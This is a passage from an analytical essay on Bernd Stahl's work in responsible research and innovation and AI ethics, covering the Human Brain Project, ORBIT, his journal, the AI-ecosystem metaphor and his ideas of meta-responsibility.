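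As a remedy, he and his colleagues proposed "responsibility by design", which means building RRI into EBRAINS itself so that it would outlast the project's funding. The plans included a permanent ethics and society committee and training for researchers. Members of the team also made a toolkit, and they discuss its limits in *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy*.

Some of the criticism came from colleagues. In *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023) describe the lab's work to anticipate the social effects of the research. They insist that foresight must actually shape the priorities of science, and say that large consortia still need better models for this. Outside the project, de Saille and Medvecky argued for "responsible stagnation", which challenges the assumption that innovation has to feed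 economic growth. Rainey and colleagues cite them as rather fundamental critics of RRI but don't answer them.

The ethics managers also got their budget from the project they were examining, and they wrote most of the accounts of their own success. They sent out questionnaires task by task, which suits a question about mice or medical records but not the question in the 2014 letter, whether the project had the right aims at all. In his 2022 talk Stahl listed the project's "licence to operate" among its ethical and social issues, which a sceptic could take to mean that the ethics team was there partly to maintain public support. But outsiders would have had much less access. A rapporteur who works in the laboratory hears about a problem long before an independent critic can read about it in a journal.

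In his own essay in Bitsch's collection, Stahl looks back at the ethics map and concludes that ethical issues change only modestly over time, so people who learn from the past can identify future ones reasonably well. That supports the kind of forecasting he had done in ETICA. Yet in his 2022 talk he described AI as a new ethical issue for the project "since 2021", ten years after ETICA had listed it, which suggests that getting a large project to take up an issue was harder than forecasting it.

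### ORBIT

Alongside the European projects, Stahl worked on RRI in Britain, mainly with Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford. She led an earlier project, with Stahl as co-investigator, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that pays for much of Britain's computing research. According to the University of Oxford, they surveyed how computing researchers saw ethics, built a network of those who were interested, ran workshops and case studies, and developed an RRI observatory to share good practice.

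The Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (ORBIT), also funded by the EPSRC, extended this work. Jirotka and Stahl led it jointly, with Stahl as director. It aimed to foster a culture of responsible innovation among people who research and develop digital technology. ORBIT closely resembles the observatory that the ETICA partners had asked European policymakers for in 2011, though it was British and backed by a research council.

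The founders turned ORBIT into a non-profit company so that it could continue beyond its research grant. In 2020 they described it as the property of Oxford and De Montfort universities. Stahl's current University of Nottingham profile lists the owners as the two universities and the company's directors, who include Stahl.

### The Journal of Responsible Technology

Stahl's early journal work was as a reviewer. While he was a reader at De Montfort, he sat on the editorial review boards of the *Journal of International Technology and Information Management* and the *Journal of Information Systems Education*, according to IRMA. His best-documented editorship came out of ORBIT. He and Jirotka had started the *ORBIT Journal* so that people working on responsible innovation in computing could exchange ideas. In 2020 they moved it to Elsevier and relaunched it as the *Journal of Responsible Technology*,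 with both as co-editors-in-chief. Elsevier publishes it on ORBIT's behalf.

In their opening editorial, *The need for responsible technology*, Jirotka and Stahl (2020) asked how technology can promote human flourishing, the ancient Greek idea of living well. They invited engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to contribute, and asked them to avoid jargon and explain how they had reached their conclusions. They particularly wanted research of practical use, noting that not every theory has any, a complaint also made about critical information systems research.

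Jirotka and Stahl acknowledged a drawback of the move to Elsevier. Authors had paid nothing to publish in the *ORBIT Journal*, but they pay a fee for each article in Elsevier's version, which is also free to read. Jirotka and Stahl expected objections, especially from their own community, because open science is one of the European Commission's official elements of RRI. The fee could also mean that the journal publishes mainly people with grants.

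They replied that a small team with few resources had struggled to keep up with modern peer review, and that a professional publisher could guarantee quality and consistency. Authors could also apply for fee waivers, notably those in countries eligible for Research4Life, a programme that gives poorer countries access to research. They judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and they invited articles on fairness in the technology business, including publishing. Their reply explains why they needed help, but is less convincing on why it had to come from a commercial publisher that charges authors, when a university or a research council might have paid for the same services. The waivers do help researchers in poor countries, but the editorial offers nothing specific to unfunded researchers in rich ones.

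## What has he argued about AI, before and since the move to Nottingham?

In March 2021, while still at De Montfort, Stahl published *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*, a book of about 120 pages that draws mainly on the SHERPA project. It is probably still the fullest statement of his views on AI. He complained that the debate on AI ethics had become a "cacophony of voices" in which the loudest were most likely to be heard. He attributed this partly to people using one term for several different things.

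### Three meanings of AI

Stahl distinguishes machine learning, general AI and what he calls converging socio-technical systems. Machine learning is his main example of "narrow" AI, which performs specific tasks. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs cannot look for cancer in pathology images without retraining. Even experts struggle to see how such a program reaches its results, which makes the results hard to predict. Machine learning also needs a lot of data, often about people.

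General AI would have intelligence like a human being's. Converging socio-technical systems combine machine learning with other technologies and with the people and organisations that use them. Stahl's examples include self-driving cars, predictive policing and software that screens job applications. There may be nobody visibly in charge of what such a system does to people, and it can narrow their choices without their noticing. A search engine does this by putting some results first.

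This last meaning is broad enough to cover much of modern computing, and Stahl admits it isn't strictly about AI in a technical sense. But it rightly draws attention to how people use the technology. A biased hiring program, for example, does harm because an employer relies on it, and better code may not change that.

His account of general AI is weaker. He treats it as another name for "good old-fashioned AI", the older research programme that tried to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols. But general AI is a goal, and that programme was only one method of pursuing it. The programme's failure over 65 years is little evidence of whether neural networks, which learn from examples, could succeed. Stahl partly corrects this later in the book, writing that general AI need not build on the older approach.

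### What people worried about

In the chapter *Ethical Issues of AI*, Stahl uses SHERPA's evidence to find out what people meant by an ethical issue. The team interviewed 42 people for ten case studies of organisations in fields such as insurance, farming and government. It also asked 250 experts to name the three most important ethical or human rights issues that AI and big data raise, and received 41 usable answers. The two studies yielded 39 issues, ranging from lack of privacy to the "awakening" of AI.

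The list shows which issues concerned people, but not how serious or likely each problem is. Inaccurate data, which is certain to occur, appears next to a vague "negative impact on democracy". Stahl therefore sorts the issues by his three meanings of AI.

Machine learning raises problems of privacy, bias and reliability. A program that matches a pathologist at identifying signs of disease in carefully labelled research data may do worse in an ordinary clinic. Socio-technical systems raise wider problems of "living in a digital world", including unemployment and the concentration of wealth. Stahl notes that the stock market value of Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Facebook rose by $3 trillion between 23 March and 19 August 2020. He also discusses a city that uses AI to steer tourists away from congestion. This may make their visit safer, but it somewhat reduces their freedom and may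 reduce trade in the districts they no longer pass through.

General AI raises what he calls metaphysical issues, such as whether a machine could be conscious or morally responsible. The organisations in the case studies were not dealing with any of these.

### Flourishing as the standard

To work out what to do about these worries, Stahl turns to human flourishing, an idea that Bynum, Rogerson's collaborator in the 1990s, had already brought into computer ethics. In its review of the book, Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, summarises the main beliefs behind it: people can flourish only in society, and they do so by using especially human abilities, above all the ability to think well about their goals.

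Stahl contrasts flourishing with two other purposes for AI, efficiency and social control. The three can overlap, since efficiency may make people richer and some control may keep them safe. The focus on flourishing also connects the book to his earlier work. The chapter *Concepts of Ethics and Their Application to AI* names critical theory of technology as one of three approaches that share this aim, along with responsible research and innovation and the capability approach, which is concerned with what people are actually able to do and be.

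Stahl considers it an advantage that few people would object to flourishing, but a standard that nearly everyone accepts will not settle many disputes. During the pandemic, privacy campaigners and public health experts disagreed about phone apps for tracing infections, and both could have appealed to flourishing. Stahl concedes that nobody can say in advance exactly when people are flourishing. He suggests using existing measures, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, its development goals and human rights. Human rights would probably have the most force, because courts can often enforce them, but courts don't need a theory of flourishing to do so.

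### Why he calls AI an ecosystem

Stahl took the ecosystem metaphor from business studies. James Moore applied it to companies in 1993, using IBM as an example of a firm that dominated the personal computer business and then lost its lead. In such an ecosystem, many organisations compete, cooperate and adapt to one another, and a change in one place can have unexpected effects elsewhere.

Stahl thinks AI works in much the same way. His example is a law requiring companies to assess an algorithm's impact. The legislature depends on standards bodies and experts to work out what an assessment should contain, companies depend on their developers to carry it out, and consumer groups pressure the companies. An ethicist who looks only at the algorithm would miss most of these relationships.

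In *From computer ethics and the ethics of AI*, published online in July 2021, Stahl wrote that ethicists in his field had organised their work first around the computer and then around AI, and he expected another technology to follow. He proposed that they prepare for an ethics of digital ecosystems, so that they would not have to start again with each new technology.

### Who answers for a fraud detector?

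The ecosystem metaphor creates a difficulty for Stahl, whose early work was about responsibility. In *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, the main article on the subject from his first year at Nottingham, Stahl (2023) says that an ecosystem cannot itself be held responsible, because it has no awareness, does not understand its position and cannot respond to punishment. But if the harm comes from the ecosystem as a whole, blaming one member may be unfair or useless.

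His example is software that financial institutions use to detect fraud, which learns from past cases. The developer is responsible for the quality of the work and for cleaning the training data, and may be best placed to notice that the software disadvantages people of a certain race or gender. The developer's employer has to comply with data protection law and give developers working conditions that let them do their jobs properly. A financial regulator sets requirements for the industry and answers to the government.

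Suppose the software wrongly blocks a customer's payments. The developer may have followed the specification, the employer may have kept to its contract, and the regulator may never have set a rule on bias. The bank, to which Stahl assigns no particular duties in this example, chose to use the software and can decide whether a person reviews its results. Each could have made the error less likely, but none controlled the outcome alone.

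Stahl's answer is meta-responsibility, the job of coordinating other people's duties. His team had this job in the Human Brain Project. In the fraud case, it might mean that the regulator asks banks for error rates by group, the banks write that requirement into their contracts, and developers get the time and data to meet it.

On this account, an ecosystem is responsible if it provides a way to establish who is answerable for what. This is a sensible test, and the blocked customer could apply it by asking who will correct the mistake. Stahl (2024), in *From Corporate Digital Responsibility to Responsible Digital Ecosystems*, went further and argued that we can't successfully ascribe responsibility in digital settings without a concept of responsible ecosystems. That seems too strong, since a court can hold a bank liable for discrimination without such a concept.

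### What he recommends

The book's practical proposals are in the chapter *AI Ecosystems for Human Flourishing*. Stahl argues that anyone who wants to intervene should first say which technologies, places and values they have in mind. They also need up-to-date technical and ethical knowledge, and rules that they can revise when they turn out to be wrong. From these requirements he derives six recommendations:

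- Use a more exact term than "AI" where possible, such as "machine learning" for a particular technique or "emerging digital technologies" for the wider field.
- Treat ethics as part of scientific excellence, so that funders would not rate a project as excellent if it ignored its social consequences.
- Develop ways to measure how AI affects flourishing, even if they are imperfect.
- Maintain and share knowledge about the benefits and risks of AI, for instance through simple labels like those for energy use.
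- Give the public and other affected groups a say in decisions.
- Make some organisation responsible for seeing that all this happens.

The last recommendation contains most of his views on regulation. Stahl doubted that a single regulator for AI would work, because nobody can define AI clearly and the regulator might end up regulating everything. He preferred a central office that would give existing regulators, such as data protection authorities, the technical expertise they often lack. He took this idea from Doteveryone, a British non-profit, though he thought its version gave one office too many tasks. He also proposed a "digital officer" inside companies, modelled on the data protection officer, whom the company pays but whose duties come from the law.

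These are moderate proposals, and the office would mostly advise and coordinate. In 2022 he co-wrote an article on a European agency for AI, an idea that the European Parliament had supported. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before there was an agreed definition of AI. Stahl's 2023 article mentions the draft act among many efforts that could help to make an AI ecosystem responsible, but does not assess its rules. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, which he co-wrote the same year, argued that companies' assessments of their own systems need to be understood as part of the wider ecosystem.

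### What the metaphor can hide

Calling the AI industry an ecosystem can make the power of its largest firms look natural, even though AI companies, unlike natural ecosystems, have owners and designers. The term can also spread responsibility so widely that no one feels very responsible.

Stahl makes the first of these objections himself. He cites Oh and colleagues, who in 2016 called the innovation ecosystem a flawed analogy, and he warns that the metaphor can serve ideological purposes by hiding the political struggles that produced today's economy. If people believe that technologies and companies simply evolve, they may also believe that the losers deserved to lose. He replies that he uses the term only as a metaphor, not a scientific description, and hopes that pointing out the dangers will help readers avoid them.

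That reply would be more convincing if his recommendations dealt with power. The book describes how a few companies have gained wealth and political influence, but none of its six recommendations would break up a company, tax it or limit what it may own. In his earlier work on the family doctors' claims system, the critical question was why a purchasing authority could keep a failed system running. Measuring flourishing and consulting the public would not have removed the authority's power, and may do little to limit a large technology company's power either.

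Stahl has a better reply to the worry about diluted responsibility, because he insists that the programmer and the company keep the duties they already have. But somebody has to coordinate those duties. In 2021 he gave that job to the central office, but in 2023 he left open whether a responsible ecosystem needs someone who can be held responsible for its consequences as a whole. If it doesn't need such a person, a company could blame the network whenever something went wrong.

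He has since returned to the metaphor in a 2026 article by Smolka, Neudert, Böschen, Stahl and Klerkx, which is listed on the website of Responsible Digital Futures, his Nottingham research group. The article sorts views of innovation ecosystems into realist, critical and pragmatist ones and begins to apply this scheme to AI. In the usual sense of those words, a realist would treat the fraud-detection ecosystem as real and try to map it. A critical researcher would ask who benefits from describing the industry that way, and a pragmatist would ask whether the description helps anyone solve a problem. Stahl's 2021 defence of the term was largely pragmatist, which is a little surprising given that he is a professor of critical research.

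### General AI, superintelligence and machine responsibility

Stahl has never treated advanced AI as an urgent problem. In July 2020, he and Jirotka opened their journal with an editorial, *The need for responsible technology*, which called the responsibility of machines "currently a marginal question". One reason they gave was that existing technology was "nowhere near" having the capabilities it would need.

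In the 2021 book, Stahl said he was agnostic about whether general AI was possible. He thought progress towards it was "exceedingly slow" and did not expect most experts to accept any system as general AI "during the coming decades". He described the theory that an AI might improve itself until it far surpassed humans, and might then help, destroy or ignore them. He wrote that such speculations were not "particularly enlightening" and mainly revealed the speculator's worldview. The abstract of *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* mentions the prospect of superintelligent machines replacing humans, but the book gives it very little space.

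His tone had changed only slightly by May 2023. He acknowledged "recent rapid technical progress" and listed superintelligence among the long-term concerns about AI. But he called such ideas strongly contested, and thought them worth considering because they were visible in the media and the public imagination. In 2024 he and Damian Eke published an article on the ethics of ChatGPT.

His description of progress as "exceedingly slow" is no longer fair. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People can still disagree about whether this amounts to general AI.

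His view of machine responsibility has lasted better because it doesn't depend on how skilled machines are. In the book, he argues that humans have ethics because they have bodies, can be hurt and will die, and because they can feel for others in the same position. A computer does not share that condition, even if it calculates far better than any human, so in his view proving a theorem would not make it capable of bearing responsibility. He suggests that a machine able to pass for a human in conversation could probably also pass for a moral agent, but thinks this would not settle whether it was one.

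It is less clear that vulnerability and empathy are necessary. Companies have neither, yet Stahl holds them responsible for the systems they use. He could answer that a company consists of people who do have them, and that courts can punish it by taking its money. A machine without property or fear would be harder to hold to account. His practical conclusion, for now, is that the makers of self-driving cars should rely on the established rules of responsibility and liability.

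A larger gap is that Stahl has written little about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. The book's index has one entry for superintelligence and none for alignment. He moves quickly from superintelligence to whether a machine could be blamed for its actions, but a system could do great damage without being conscious or blameworthy. People who worry about existential risk mostly want to know whether humans could control such a system. His concept of meta-responsibility might help people decide who should test a dangerous system, but not what the test should be.

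### Research at Nottingham

Responsible Digital Futures began in late 2022, soon after Stahl arrived, as an interest group for people in computer science and other departments, with some members from outside the university. It marked its first anniversary as a research group in March 2026. Its members meet monthly for talks and work on subjects well beyond AI ecosystems. One project, Gendernet, studied how online misogyny affects people's wellbeing and willingness to take part online.

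Stahl has continued to write for both academics and practitioners. In 2025 he published a framework for value sensitive design in digital ecosystems in the *European Journal of Information Systems*, a journal in his original discipline. Value sensitive design is a method for building human values into a technology during its design. It is easiest to apply when one team controls the design, which is seldom true of an ecosystem. The same year he and five co-authors produced, with BCS, the British professional body for computing, *Getting Started with Tech Ethics*, an introduction for IT professionals.

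His largest current test of the ecosystem idea is ROSALIE, a comparison of how people in Britain and Germany understand and assign responsibility for AI. Stahl leads the British side and works with his Nottingham colleagues Helena Webb and Lydia Farina. The German Research Foundation (DFG) and Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council fund the project, and the DFG describes its design in *RespOnSible ArtificiaL Intelligence Ecosystems*. The researchers plan 30 expert interviews, half in each country, and three focus groups with participants from both. They will also study ten organisations, five in each country, using documents and three to five interviews per organisation, and hold two workshops with experts.

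The project started in 2025, and the DFG lists no results yet. It should supply some of the evidence that the 2023 article lacked, since its fraud case was only an illustration. But with five organisations per country, the researchers may find it hard to tell differences between countries from differences between types of organisation, such as hospitals and banks.

Stahl is also considering what comes after AI, as he advised others to do in 2021. In an email to the group, *RDF next presentation*, he announced a talk for 11 February 2026 on DEFINITE, his working name for a project on the democratic governance of "post-silicon" computing. He called it "early-stage work in progress" and said he was trying out the ideas in public for the first time.
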